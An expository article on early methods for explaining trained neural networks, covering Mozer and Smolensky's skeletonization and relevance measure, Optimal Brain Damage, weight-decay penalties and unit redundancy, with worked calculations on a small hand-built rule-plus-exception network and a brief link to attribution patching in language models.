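# Pruning, weight statistics and unit-response mapping as ways of explaining trained neural networks

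## Trained networks and the difficulty of explaining them

An artificial neural network is a computing system made of many simple processors, called units, which pass numbers to one another along connections of varying strength. A training procedure adjusts the connections, example by example, until the outputs are correct, so nobody writes down the rule the network follows. In the mid-1980s psychologists and computer scientists began to train small networks as models of reading, perception and reasoning, and they soon had networks that performed well but that they could not explain. In the following decade they developed pruning, weight statistics and unit-response mapping, three families of methods for finding out what the training had produced.

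### Units, weights and layers

Each unit carries a number, its activation. In the description that Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, gave for readers new to the subject, one unit influences another by its activation multiplied by the strength of the connection between them. That strength is the weight. A positive weight makes the connection excitatory, a negative weight makes it inhibitory. The receiving unit $j$ adds up everything that reaches it, together with a constant of its own:

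$$x_j = b_j + \sum_i w_{ji}\,y_i$$

Here $y_i$ is the activation of the sending unit $i$, $w_{ji}$ is the weight from $i$ to $j$, and $b_j$ is the bias. A unit with a large negative bias stays off unless it receives strong positive input, while one with a positive bias stays on unless negative input outweighs the bias. *Connectionist Learning Procedures* (Hinton, 1989) treats the bias as the weight on an extra connection from a unit whose activation is always 1, so that training can adjust it along with the other weights.

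The unit then turns its summed input into an activation by means of an activation function. The usual choice in these years was the logistic function:

$$y_j = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x_j}}$$

A unit's output follows an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1 as its summed input increases. An input of 0 gives 0.5, 2 gives 0.88, 5 gives 0.993 and −5 gives 0.007. Beyond about 5 in either direction, the unit is almost fully on or off. Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1988), in *Perspectives in Memory Research*, compared the curve to the firing rate of a nerve cell, which is zero below a threshold, rises with the input and then levels off. They acknowledged that the model leaves out much else about nerve cells.

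In a layered network, the input units hold the pattern the experimenter presents, the output units hold the answer, and any units in between are called hidden units. Activation flows only from input to output.

Hidden units matter because some tasks are impossible without them. The standard example is exclusive-or, in which a network receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and must output 1 only when exactly one of them is on. The network must give the same answer when both inputs are off as when both are on, and no single weighted sum of the inputs can produce the right answer for all four patterns. In *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985) drew a network that solves the problem with one hidden unit. Each input has a weight of +1 to the output unit, which comes on when its total exceeds 0.5. The hidden unit comes on only when both inputs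 are on, and it has a weight of −2 to the output unit. The output unit's total is therefore 1 when one input is on, which turns it on, and 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 when both are on, which leaves it off.

### Training by back-propagation

Rumelhart and his colleagues designed that network by hand. Their report is famous for back-propagation, the procedure that makes such design unnecessary. The experimenter presents an input pattern and computes the activations layer by layer up to the output, which is wrong at first. The error is the squared difference between the output and the target, summed over output units and patterns. The procedure then works backwards to find how much a small change in each weight would change the error, and moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers it.

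For an output unit with target $t$ and activation $y$, the error signal is

$$\delta = (t-y)\,y\,(1-y)$$

A hidden unit has no target, so it gets its error signal from the units it feeds, each one's signal weighted by the connection to it:

$$\delta_j = y_j(1-y_j)\sum_k \delta_k w_{kj}$$

Every weight then changes by the learning rate times the error signal of the receiving unit times the activation of the sending unit. Suppose an output unit has an activation of 0.6 when it should be 1. Its error signal is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.096. A hidden unit with activation 0.8 and a weight of 2 to that output has an error signal of 0.8 × 0.2 × (0.096 × 2), or about 0.031. At a learning rate of 0.5, the weight from the hidden unit to the output rises by 0.038, and the weight to the hidden unit from an input with activation 1 rises by 0.015. Training repeats such small corrections over hundreds or thousands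 of sweeps.

The weights have to start at small random values. If they all started equal, hidden units with the same connections would always receive identical corrections and could never learn different functions. Training can also fail because the procedure only moves towards lower error and may stop at a local minimum instead of the lowest point. Rumelhart and colleagues reported that this happened in only two of the hundreds of times they trained a network on exclusive-or.

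### A working network without an account of its workings

This procedure doesn't specify how the network should do the task. The error depends only on the outputs, so any hidden activations that lead to the right outputs are equally good. Smolensky described connectionist networks (the usual name for the whole class) as able to "program themselves". The weights are the program, and there is no programmer's explanation of how it works.

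Rumelhart and his colleagues drew by hand a network that solves exclusive-or with one hidden unit and direct connections from input to output. When they used back-propagation to find the weights for the same layout, it reached a different solution after 558 sweeps through the four patterns. The hidden unit had a positive bias and a weight of −6.4 from each input, so it came on only when both inputs were off. Its weight to the output unit was −9.4. The output unit had a bias of 6.3 and a weight of −4.2 from each input. With both inputs off, the hidden unit is on and keeps the output off. With one input on, the hidden unit is off and the output unit receives about 6.3 − 4.2 = 2.1, so it comes on. With both on, it receives 6.3 − 8.4 = −2.1 and stays off. This is roughly a mirror image of the hand-drawn network. Both are correct, and only someone who worked through the weights could tell which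 one the training had reached.

That network has five weights and two biases. Bullinaria's *Analyzing the Internal Representations of Trained Neural Networks* sets out to explain a much larger network for reading aloud. It has 13 groups of 26 input units for letters, 300 hidden units and two groups of 38 output units for speech sounds. Every unit is connected to every unit in the next layer, so there are about 124,000 weights. After training on 2,998 one-syllable words, the network pronounced all of them correctly, including irregular ones, and 98.8 per cent of a standard list of 166 made-up words. It can clearly do the task, but a printout of its weights would not help anyone understand how.

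Mozer and Smolensky complained in *Skeletonization* that when you open up a network, as with a brain, "all you can see is a big pile of goo". Later writers kept quoting this sentence.

### Local and distributed representation

Sheer number is one part of the trouble. The other is the way in which hidden units share the work between them.

A network would be easiest to read if each thing had its own unit: one for chimpanzees, one for gorillas, one for onions. This is called a local representation. In a distributed representation, each thing corresponds to a pattern of activation over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many things. Sejnowski and Rosenberg considered the same question for the brain, and thought the answer almost certainly lay between one cell per item and most of the cells in an area for every item.

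Connectionists had good reasons to like distributed codes. In a chapter of *Parallel Distributed Processing* (Rumelhart and McClelland, 1986), the two-volume work that made the approach widely known, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart give the example of somebody who learns that chimpanzees like onions and now thinks it more likely that gorillas do too. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose the pattern for chimpanzee over four units is 1, 1, 0, 1 and the pattern for gorilla is 1, 1, 1, 0. The network stores the new fact by adding 0.2 to the weight from each unit active in the chimpanzee pattern to a "likes onions" unit. The chimpanzee pattern now sends that unit 0.6 more than before, and the gorilla pattern, which shares two active units with it, sends 0.4 more, without a separate rule about apes. If each animal had its own unit instead, the gorilla's input to the "likes onions" unit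 would not have changed.

Back-propagation produces codes in which a single unit doesn't stand for anything we have a word for, even when the network isn't designed to use them. In another of the 1985 experiments, Rumelhart and colleagues gave a network eight inputs and eight outputs with only three hidden units between them, and trained it to turn on the output that matched the input. Three on-off units have exactly eight combinations, so one would expect a binary code, but several of the codes they report contained a hidden unit at half activation. The first hidden unit was fully on for the third, fourth and seventh inputs, half on for the first and sixth, and off for the other three. We can say little more about what that unit represents than to list these responses.

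Hinton cautions that "local" and "distributed" describe a relation between a network and the vocabulary used to describe its task, not properties of the network alone. This caution applies to every method of interpretation. In a language that had a single word for "third, fourth or seventh input", a unit that was on for exactly those inputs would be a perfectly good local representation. It is always possible to invent such a language, but much of the argument over individual units depends on whether the invented words are worth having.

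### Networks as models of the mind, 1986 to 1995

Engineers may sometimes be content with a black box, but Bullinaria mentions countries where it is illegal to refuse someone credit without giving a reason, and a neural network's output is not generally accepted as one. The difficulty was greater for psychologists, because the network itself was supposed to be the explanation. Rumelhart and McClelland wrote in their preface that they hoped above all to offer cognitive psychologists an alternative to the models that had dominated the field for about a decade. Those older models treated thought as the manipulation of symbols by explicit rules, which researchers could read.

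The alternative caught on fast. In 1988 Smolensky wrote that it had gone from an obscure cult to a movement with models of vision, language, inference and motor control, and with conferences that resembled "connectionist pep rallies". He was an advocate, but in the same article he listed among his doubts that the models were very hard to analyse for the high-level properties needed to study human competence. Berkeley, in *What the #$*%! is a Subsymbol?*, quotes Robinson's more pessimistic verdict of 1992: "We may have to accept the inexplicable nature of mature networks". Dawson and Medler (1996), in *Of Mushrooms and Machine Learning*, thought that colleagues had become reluctant even to try to explain their networks, and that this had strengthened McCloskey's 1991 argument that networks nobody understands should not count as theories of cognition.

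Researchers who did try to explain trained networks used three methods. Some removed units to measure how much worse the network performed without each one. Others analyzed the learned weights and the patterns of hidden activity for regularities, such as which weights are large and which inputs produce similar activity. A third group borrowed from physiology and recorded one unit at a time while presenting the inputs, to find which inputs activate it. Berkeley likens this to recording from single cells in a living brain, and Dawson and Medler call it "wiretapping".

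### The example network

It helps to have one network small enough to work through by hand, whose workings are known before any method touches it. The one below is built by hand for illustration, after a task that Mozer and Smolensky used. It has four inputs, A, B, C and D, each 0 or 1, two hidden units, H1 and H2, and one output. All three computing units use the logistic function, written here as σ:

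$$H_1 = \sigma(10A + 10B - 15)$$

$$H_2 = \sigma(5 - 10(A+B+C+D))$$

$$\text{output} = \sigma(10H_1 + 10H_2 - 5)$$

The output should be on when A and B are both on, regardless of C and D, and also when no input is on. Mozer and Smolensky called this a rule plus an exception. H1 handles the rule, since its summed input is 5 when A and B are both on and −5 or less otherwise. H2 handles the exception. Its summed input is 5 when no input is on, and any single active input lowers it to −5. Either hidden unit alone is enough to overcome the output's bias of −5.

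Take the pattern with A, B and C on. H1 receives 10 + 10 − 15 = 5 and stands at 0.993. H2 receives 5 − 30 = −25 and is off. The output receives 9.93 − 5 = 4.93, which gives 0.993. The sixteen possible patterns fall into four kinds:

| Input | Patterns | Correct answer | H1 | H2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B both on | 4 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.000 | 0.993 |
| Nothing on | 1 | 1 | 0.000 | 0.993 | 0.993 |
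| Exactly one of A and B on | 8 | 0 | 0.007 | 0.007 if C and D are both off (2 patterns), otherwise 0.000 | 0.008 in those 2 patterns, otherwise 0.007 |
| Only C, only D, or only C and D on | 3 | 0 | 0.000 | 0.007 with one on (2 patterns), 0.000 with both on | 0.007 |

An entry of 0.000 means less than 0.0005.

The task does need hidden units, because a single weighted sum can't give the right answers even when C and D are off. Such a sum would have weights *a* and *b* on A and B and a bias *c*, and it would have to be positive for "on" and negative for "off". The blank pattern requires *c* > 0 and the pattern with both A and B on requires *a* + *b* + *c* > 0, so *a* + *b* + 2*c* must be positive. But A alone requires *a* + *c* < 0 and B alone requires *b* + *c* < 0, so *a* + *b* + 2*c* must also be negative, which is impossible.

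Trained weights are never as round as these, but the way the two units split the task is realistic. Mozer and Smolensky trained a network with two hidden units on this task, using activations from −1 to 1 instead of the 0 to 1 used here, and back-propagation produced one unit for the rule and one for the exception.

Even a network this small has an equivalent with different weights. It can be made by reversing the signs in H1, so that its summed input is 15 − 10A − 10B, changing H1's weight to the output from 10 to −10, and raising the output's bias from −5 to 5. Reversing the sign of a logistic unit's input turns an activation of *y* into 1 − *y*, and the other two changes cancel that exactly, so both networks give the same output for all sixteen patterns. But in the new network H1 is off for the four patterns in which A and B are both on, and on for the other twelve.

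## Relevance: what a network loses without a unit

The example network needs one hidden unit, H1, for four patterns and the other, H2, only for the blank one. Yet both have a weight of 10 to the output, which would suggest that they are equally important. In 1988 Mozer and Smolensky proposed measuring a unit's importance by removing it and seeing how much worse the network does. They called the result the unit's relevance. Removing the least relevant units one after another leaves a skeleton network, which they hoped would be easier to describe than the original.

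### Error with and without a unit

The relevance of unit $i$ is

$$\rho_i = E_{\text{without unit } i} - E_{\text{with unit } i}$$

where $E$ is the network's error over the whole training set. If the relevance is 0, the network does equally well without the unit, and if it is negative, the network does better.

Mozer and Smolensky gave four reasons why a unit with large outgoing weights may still have little influence, so those weights can mislead as a guide to relevance, though using them would take much less computation. The unit's effects on the next layer may cancel, as when it excites two units equally and those two have opposite effects on the output. The receiving units may be saturated. For example, a logistic unit with an input of 20 from other units changes its output by only about two billionths when it receives 10 more. The receiving units may also have only small weights to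 the layer above. Finally, the unit may have nearly the same activation for every pattern. If its activation is always 0.9 and its outgoing weight is 10, it always adds 9 to the receiving unit's input, and raising that unit's bias by 9 would have the same effect.

The exact measure is slow to compute. Every unit needs its own pass through the training set, so *n* units and *p* patterns take *n* × *p* presentations. The example network needs 32. Bullinaria's reading network, with 300 hidden units and 2,998 training words, would need about 900,000. The work starts again after each removal, because losing one unit can change how much the others matter. Testing single weights is slower still. The time for one round of such tests grows with the number of patterns times the square of the number of weights, according to *Neural Smithing* (Reed and Marks, 1999), a textbook on training networks. The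 exact measure is also harder to obtain if the training set changes over time or the experimenter doesn't have it.

### The estimate from a derivative

Mozer and Smolensky therefore looked for an approximation. They imagined a coefficient $\alpha_i$ on each unit, which they called its attentional strength, that scales everything the unit sends out:

$$y_j = f\Big(\sum_i w_{ji}\,\alpha_i\,y_i\Big)$$

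At $\alpha_i = 1$ the unit works normally and at $\alpha_i = 0$ it has no influence, so relevance is the error at 0 minus the error at 1. Now lower the coefficient slightly, from 1 to some value γ. The error changes by about (γ − 1) times its derivative with respect to $\alpha_i$. The approximation consists in assuming that this holds all the way down to γ = 0, where γ − 1 is −1:

$$\hat\rho_i = -\left.\frac{\partial E}{\partial \alpha_i}\right|_{\alpha_i = 1}$$

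They measured the slope of the error with the unit fully on and extended it in a straight line to the point where the unit is off. The coefficient always stays at 1, so it adds nothing to the network and is used only to derive the formula.

Back-propagation gives this slope for every unit in a single backward sweep. Let $\delta_k$ be the rate at which the error falls as unit $k$'s summed input rises. Then

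$$\hat\rho_i = \sum_{\text{patterns}} y_i \sum_k \delta_k\,w_{ki}$$

which is the same weighted sum of error signals that a hidden unit receives in training, multiplied by the unit's own activation.

Two adjustments made the estimate usable. The derivative fluctuated strongly during training, so Mozer and Smolensky kept a running average, with 0.8 of the old value and 0.2 of the new reading:

$$\hat\rho_i(t+1) = 0.8\,\hat\rho_i(t) - 0.2\,\frac{\partial E(t)}{\partial \alpha_i}$$

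If the average is 0.30 and a new reading is 0.10, the average moves to 0.26. Each reading loses about half its influence in three steps.

Mozer and Smolensky's other adjustment was to measure relevance with the linear error, $|t-y|$, while still training the network by back-propagation on the squared error, $(t-y)^2$. The slope of the squared error contains the factor $t-y$, which goes to zero as the output approaches the target. The estimated relevance of every unit would then go to zero too, even for units the network needs. The slope of the linear error with respect to the output is always 1 or −1. Using two errors requires two backward sweeps, one for the weight changes and one for relevance.

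### Both measures on the example network

With both hidden units, the example network's linear error over the sixteen patterns is 0.115. Without H1, the output for each of the four patterns with A and B on falls from 0.993 to 0.007. The total error rises to 4.056, so the relevance of H1 is 3.94. Without H2, the network gets only the blank pattern wrong. The total error is 1.099, so the relevance of H2 is 0.98.

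We can estimate the same quantities one pattern at a time. When A and B are both on, the output unit's slope is 0.993 × 0.007, or 0.0071. Multiplying this by the weight of 10 and H1's activation of 0.993 gives 0.0705 per pattern, or 0.282 for the four such patterns. The patterns with exactly one of A and B on subtract 0.004, because H1's small leftover activation makes their outputs slightly worse. The estimate for H1 is therefore 0.278, and the same calculation gives 0.069 for H2.

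The estimate ranks the units correctly and gets the ratio between them right, but both values are about 14 times too small. When both A and B are on, the output unit receives 4.93, where the logistic curve is nearly flat. Lowering H1's coefficient to 0.9 therefore reduces the output only from 0.993 to 0.981, while lowering it to 0.5 reduces the output to 0.49. Nearly all the damage happens in the middle of the coefficient's range, so the slope at the top end barely reflects it.

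Underestimating relevance does no harm if it affects every unit equally, because skeletonization uses only the units' ranking. It becomes a problem when the network has learned some patterns better than others. Suppose H2's outgoing weight is 8.95 instead of 10, so that the blank pattern's output is 0.98, which is still a good answer. The table gives the results for this network and for one with a weight of 6.43, where the blank pattern's output is 0.80.

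| Output for the blank pattern | Exact relevance, linear error (H1, H2) | Estimate, linear error (H1, H2) | Estimate, squared error (H1, H2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.993 | 3.94, 0.98 | 0.278, 0.069 | 0.0040, 0.0010 |
| 0.98 | 3.94, 0.97 | 0.278, 0.173 | 0.0040, 0.0069 |
| 0.80 | 3.94, 0.79 | 0.278, 1.021 | 0.0040, 0.409 |

At 0.98, the squared error wrongly ranks H2 as more relevant than H1, but the linear error ranks them correctly. At 0.80, the linear error also gets the order wrong, rating H2 nearly four times as relevant as H1. The exact measure gives the correct order in every case.

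This happens because the squared error has two factors that vanish near the target, the remaining error $t-y$ and the slope of the logistic curve, $y(1-y)$. The linear error removes only the first. At an output of 0.98, the blank pattern counts about 2.5 times as much as one of H1's patterns in the linear estimate and about 6.9 times as much in the squared one. Since H1 has four patterns, it stays ahead under the linear error but falls behind under the squared error. With H1's patterns at 0.993, the squared error gets the order wrong once the blank pattern's output drops below about 0.985, and the linear error does so below about 0.965. The linear error therefore helps only over a narrow range, and the estimate depends on training all the patterns to about the same accuracy.

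### The same estimate in language models

Researchers now use a similar estimate, called attribution patching, on language models. It approximates activation patching, which looks for the parts of a model that carry out a task by replacing one part's activation with its value on a different input and measuring how the output changes. Like exact relevance, activation patching needs one run per part. Attribution patching instead estimates the change in output by multiplying the change in activation by the output's derivative with respect to that activation. According to *RelP* (2025), this needs only two forward passes and one backward pass. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) describes attribution patching as a standard tool for locating such parts, but also lists several known failures.

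Saturation can still make slope-based estimates wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives an example in which a function changes by 0.993 but its slope at the end point is only 0.034, so the estimate would be 29 times too small. The usual remedy, which *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes for language models, is to average the slope along a path between the two inputs instead of taking it at one end. *EAP-GP* (2025) explains that in practice this means summing over a limited number of points.

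The same idea works on the example network if the path runs along the attentional coefficient. For the blank pattern, the slopes at coefficients of 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0 are 0.07, 0.73, 2.48, 0.69 and 0.07. Their average, with the two end points at half weight, is 0.99, close to the true fall in the output of 0.986. This takes five times as much computation as using only the slope at 1, which gives an estimate 14 times too small.

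*When Attribution Patching Lies* also mentions Guided-AP, a method that makes a few exact measurements and learns from them how to correct the other estimates. A crude version would measure H1 exactly, find that its estimate is 14.2 times too small, and multiply H2's estimate by the same factor. In the original example network, this gives 0.97 for H2, close to the true value of 0.98. But in the network whose blank pattern is at 0.98, it gives 2.4 when the true value is 0.97, so it isn't safe to use one correction factor for all units.

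### Removal as setting a unit to zero

Even the exact measure has a weakness, because it can give a unit different relevance in equivalent networks. Removing a unit means replacing its activation with 0, which holds a unit that runs from 0 to 1 permanently off. In the equivalent version of the example network with H1's signs reversed, H1 is on for twelve patterns instead of four, and it keeps the output off. Removing H1 therefore turns the output on for every pattern. This makes eleven answers wrong instead of four, and H1's relevance is 10.84 instead of 3.94.

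Reversing H2 instead raises its relevance to 10.82 while H1 stays at 3.94, so the exception now seems to matter more than the rule, even though the two networks give the same output for all sixteen patterns. Exact relevance therefore depends partly on how training happened to arrange the signs and biases.

Mozer and Smolensky's own simulations largely avoid this problem because their activations run from −1 to 1. Zero is halfway between on and off, and reversing the signs of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights does not change its relevance. A unit with constant activation remains a problem on either scale. By their own argument it is unimportant, since a bias could replace it. But if its activation is 0.9 and its outgoing weight is 10, removing it lowers the next unit's input by 9 and may ruin the output until retraining adjusts the bias. One way to avoid both problems is to replace the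 unit's activation with its average over the training patterns instead of with 0.

### Finding the inputs and units that matter

Mozer and Smolensky tested their relevance estimate on five small problems. In three of them, they knew the right answer and checked whether the estimate matched it.

The first is the cue salience problem. A network with four inputs, one hidden unit and one output learned ten patterns in which input A always agreed with the output, B and C agreed with it to a lesser extent and D not at all. The network could get everything right by attending to A. (The task doesn't need a hidden unit. They included one so as to use the same three-layer design throughout.) These are the averages over 100 runs with different starting weights:

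| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the output | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Weight to the hidden unit | 3.15 | 1.23 | 0.83 | −0.01 |
| Exact relevance | 5.36 | under 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Estimated relevance | 0.46 | −0.03 | 0.01 | −0.02 |

The weights follow the correlations, and B has more than a third of A's weight even though the network doesn't need B. Relevance separates A from the other three inputs far more sharply, because A's average weight is larger than the other three combined, so A determines the sign of the hidden unit's input whatever the others do. A also ranks first by the estimate, though its estimated relevance is about 12 times too small, much as in the example network. The order of the three useless inputs is unreliable. Pruning by the estimate would remove B first and pruning by the exact measure would remove D first, though the choice makes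 no difference in this problem.

The example network's task is the rule-plus-exception problem. Over 100 runs, Mozer and Smolensky's average relevance estimate was 1.49 for the unit that learned the rule and 0.17 for the unit that learned the exception, with standard errors of 0.003 and 0.005. When they used the squared error instead, the order reversed, with 0.029 for the rule and 0.033 for the exception. They explained that back-propagation always learned the exception last, so the error on the exception was larger than on the other cases when they measured. The weakened H2 imitates this situation. Their values are not directly comparable with the example network's, because on a scale from −1 to 1 a unit that is off still sends something to the output.

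Removing the less relevant unit leaves a network that follows the rule "on when A and B are both on" and gets fifteen of the sixteen patterns right. Mozer and Smolensky accepted the error, writing that if the aim is to understand a network, a simple one that is right in 95 per cent of cases may be preferable to a complex one that is always right.

For the train problem they needed the complete procedure:

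1. Train the network until every output is within a set margin of its target.
2. Compute the estimated relevance of each unit.
3. Remove the unit with the smallest value.
4. Repeat these steps a fixed number of times.

The trains come from a study of human category learning by Medin, Wattenmaker and Michalski. Each train has seven features, and the task is to tell eastbound trains from westbound ones. Long car and triangular load are enough to do this, and so are open car and white wheels. But six of the seven features are partly correlated with the answer, and a trained network with seven inputs and one hidden unit used nearly all of them. Skeletonization cut the inputs from seven to two, and in all 100 runs it ended with one of the two sufficient pairs. Since there are 21 possible pairs, removing inputs at random would succeed 9.5 per cent of the time. Other trimming procedures tested in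 the paper succeeded in 50 to 90 per cent of runs. This is the paper's best evidence for the measure itself, because it beat both chance and rival measures on a task with a known answer.

Mozer and Smolensky left open how many units to remove. They fixed the number in advance, which was easy when they already knew that two inputs were enough. They suggested watching the smallest relevance value, since a sudden large increase may mean that the next removal will do serious damage. Reed and Marks describe the rule as deleting a unit when its relevance falls below some threshold, but someone still has to choose that threshold.

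The suggestion would only just work in the example network, where removing H2 raises the smallest estimate fourfold, from 0.069 to 0.278. A clearer signal in this case is that step 1 of the procedure would never finish, because with only H1 left, the output depends on a single weighted sum of the inputs, and no such sum can solve the task.

### Learning with spare units

The two remaining experiments concern learning. A network with many hidden units learns quickly but may generalize badly, while a small one generalizes better but learns slowly or gets stuck. Mozer and Smolensky aimed to get both advantages by starting with a large network and trimming it.

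A four-bit multiplexor has four data inputs and two control inputs, and its output must copy whichever data input the control inputs select. One experiment compared an ordinary network of four hidden units with one that began with eight and was trimmed to four, with retraining after each removal. A run counted as a failure if the network had not learned the task within 1,000 sweeps through the training set. Over 100 runs, the ordinary network failed 17 per cent of the time and the trimmed network never failed. The ordinary network took a median of 52 sweeps. The trimmed network took 25 with eight hidden units and 45 in total to get down to four, so it was slightly faster even with the trimming included.

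The random mapping problem used ten training sets, each pairing twenty random patterns of 20 inputs with random two-element outputs, so there was no regularity to learn. Over 100 runs per training set, an ordinary network with two hidden units failed 17 per cent of the time, compared with 8.3 per cent for a network trimmed from six hidden units to two. Results varied widely between sets. The trimmed network did better on nine of them and never failed on four of those nine. On the remaining set, the fifth, the ordinary network failed 38 times out of 100 and the trimmed network failed 55 times, which was two-thirds of all the trimmed network's failures.

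Both results support starting with spare units more clearly than they support the relevance measure. The eight-unit network had learned the multiplexor in every run before any unit was removed, which leaves only the question of why trimming did not lose the solution. Mozer and Smolensky do not report removing hidden units at random and retraining in the same way for comparison. They note with some surprise that removing a hidden unit often left the network within its margin even before retraining. If that is common, a less careful choice of unit might have worked nearly as well.

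Reed and Marks report that Segee and Carter found a unit's relevance to be a good predictor of how much the error would rise if a fault destroyed the unit's largest weight. Segee and Carter also found that trimmed networks were not significantly more sensitive to such faults than untrimmed ones, which is unexpected because trimmed networks have fewer parameters.

### Optimal Brain Damage and the second derivative

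Mozer and Smolensky noted that the procedure would also work for single connections, and that Yann Le Cun had independently developed something similar. Le Cun's version became better known. In *Optimal Brain Damage*, Le Cun, Denker and Solla wanted smaller networks that would run faster and generalize better from limited data. They called the increase in error caused by deleting a parameter its saliency. This is relevance for a weight instead of a unit, and they also had to estimate it.

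Their starting point was the standard expansion of the error for small changes $\delta u_i$ in the parameters $u_i$:

$$\delta E \approx \sum_i g_i\,\delta u_i + \tfrac12\sum_i h_{ii}\,\delta u_i^2 + \tfrac12\sum_{i\neq j} h_{ij}\,\delta u_i\,\delta u_j$$

Here $g_i$ is the slope of the error with respect to parameter $i$, and the $h$ terms describe its curvature. Once training has converged, the network is at a minimum and all the slopes are zero, so the first sum drops out. Le Cun and colleagues also ignored the third sum, which assumes that deleting several weights does as much damage as deleting each of them separately, and everything beyond second order. Deleting a weight changes it by $-u_k$, which leaves

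$$s_k = \tfrac12\,h_{kk}\,u_k^2$$

A weight of 0.5 with a curvature of 0.2 has a saliency of 0.025. A weight of 2 with a curvature of 0.01 has a saliency of 0.02, so pruning would remove it first, although it is four times as large.

The dropped first sum also explains why the squared error suits skeletonization so badly. A unit's estimated relevance is minus the sum, over its outgoing weights, of each weight times the slope of the error with respect to that weight. If training has brought those slopes to zero, the estimate from the same error is zero for every unit, however much the network depends on that unit. Mozer and Smolensky avoided this by changing the error, and Le Cun and colleagues by using the second derivative.

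"Optimal Brain Damage" tested the method on a network for recognizing handwritten and printed digits, with about 100,000 connections that shared 2,578 adjustable parameters. Deleting parameters in order of saliency raised the error much less than deleting the smallest ones first. Random deletion raised it too much to fit on the same graph. The sum of the saliencies was close to the actual increase in error for the first 800 or so deletions, about 30 per cent of the parameters, but was too low after that. With retraining, the network performed almost as well on both training and test examples after some 1,500 deletions.

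Reed and Marks object that removing a weight entirely is not a small change, so an expansion for small changes may predict its effect badly. In the example network, the formula predicts that squared error will rise by 0.040 when H1's outgoing weight is removed and by 0.0099 when H2's is removed, but the actual increases are 3.95 and 0.99. In their own trained network, with ten inputs, three hidden units and ten outputs, Reed and Marks found that low saliencies were reasonable predictors at first but much less reliable once they had removed part of the network.

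Hassibi and Stork's later method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, keeps the third sum and readjusts the remaining weights at each deletion. The paper that presents it, *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, warns that a network may need some of its small weights to keep its error low. The method needs a table with one entry for every pair of weights, about 450,000 entries for a network of 671 weights.

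Work on much larger networks has kept both kinds of score. Vadera and Ameen (2020), in *Methods for Pruning Deep Neural Networks*, survey more than 150 studies and group skeletonization with Optimal Brain Damage as methods that estimate how sensitive the error is to a removal. Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues (2020), in *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow*, found a bias in scores of the form weight times slope, including skeletonization's. For several common activation functions, though not the logistic, these scores add up to the same total in every layer, so the more weights a layer has, the lower their average score. A procedure that ranks all the weights once and deletes the lowest can therefore delete an entire layer. Tanaka and colleagues proved that recomputing the scores as pruning proceeds prevents this, provided the scores are positive.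 Mozer and Smolensky recomputed their scores after each removal, but some were negative, as the cue salience table shows.

### Penalties that make weights decay

Adding a penalty for large weights to the error steers training towards small networks without removing anything. The simplest penalty is the sum of the squared weights. Its slope with respect to a weight $w$ is $2w$, so every correction also shrinks the weight in proportion to its size, and a weight that doesn't help lower the error decays towards zero.

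The disadvantage of weight decay is that it shrinks useful large weights at the same rate as useless small ones. Rumelhart suggested the penalty $w^2/(1+w^2)$, whose slope is $2w/(1+w^2)^2$. The slope is 0.64 for a weight of 0.5 but only 0.015 for a weight of 5, so the penalty shrinks small weights and barely affects large ones. In *Generalization by Weight-Elimination with Application to Forecasting*, Weigend, Rumelhart and Huberman point out that penalizing complexity amounts to assuming a distribution for the weights before seeing the data.

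Hanson and Pratt, in *Comparing Biases for Minimal Network Construction with Back-Propagation*, penalized the total weight of each hidden unit to remove entire units. They started with ten hidden units on exclusive-or and on a four-input version of it. They then counted how many units the trained network actually used by removing each one in turn and testing the network on the training set, which is the exact form of Mozer and Smolensky's measure. The penalties reduced the number. On a spoken-digit task, the average fell from 17 hidden units to 12, and recognition of new recordings improved.

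But learning became less dependable, and up to 75 per cent of runs on exclusive-or-type problems failed to reach a solution in the time allowed. Mozer and Smolensky cited these experiments as a reason for removing units outright. In their experience, a network that must reduce two kinds of error at once often settles on a compromise that only partly reduces each. Le Cun and colleagues group skeletonization's coefficients with the penalty methods and complain that all of them need delicate tuning. That is unfair to skeletonization, because its coefficient is always 1 and only the stopping point needs to be chosen.

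## Redundancy, repair and what a pruned network can explain

Pruning identifies the parts a network can do without. Those parts may still have been doing something in the original network, as adding one unit to the example network shows. Someone who understands the small network left after pruning may still not understand the large one it came from.

### Two copies of one unit

Suppose the example network also has a copy of H1, with the same incoming weights and the same weight of 10 to the output. When A and B are both on, H1 and its copy each send 9.93 to the output unit. This raises the output unit's summed input from 4.93 to 14.9, so the output is almost exactly 1. The linear error over the sixteen patterns falls from 0.115 to 0.090.

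Removing either copy brings the error back to 0.115, so each has a relevance of only 0.025. Removing both raises the error to 4.056, an increase of 3.97. H2, the unit for the exception, still has a relevance of 0.98, so an experimenter who tested one unit at a time would rate it 40 times as important as either unit for the rule. The estimate from the derivative is −0.004 for each copy, which wrongly suggests that the network would improve without it.

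Yet each copy sends the output as much as H1 did when it was alone, and either is enough to turn the output on. Relevance measures what a unit adds while all the others are present, which here is almost nothing. When their networks survived the loss of a hidden unit without retraining, Mozer and Smolensky inferred that the networks were not spreading the solution over all their hidden units. The copied H1 suggests another possibility, that several units share the solution and overlap.

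Skeletonization handles a duplicated unit because it recomputes relevance after every removal. Once one copy is removed, the other's exact relevance rises to 3.94. A procedure that ranked the three units once and deleted the lowest two would delete both copies, and the network would then get all four of the rule's patterns wrong.

Reed and Marks point out the opposite failure, in which two units cancel each other at the output. Together they have no effect, but removing either one alone changes the output a lot, so a method that tests single units will keep both. This happens in the example network if we replace the copy of H1 with two units, P and Q, that both come on whenever C is on. P's weight to the output is 10 and Q's is −10.

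| Extra units | Removed | Rise in error | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of H1 | One copy | 0.025 | 0 |
| Copy of H1 | Both copies | 3.97 | 4 |
| Copy of H1 | H2 | 0.98 | 1 |
| P and Q | P | 1.93 | 2 |
| P and Q | Q | 5.90 | 6 |
| P and Q | P and Q | 0.00 | 0 |
| P and Q | H1 | 3.94 | 4 |
| P and Q | H2 | 0.98 | 1 |

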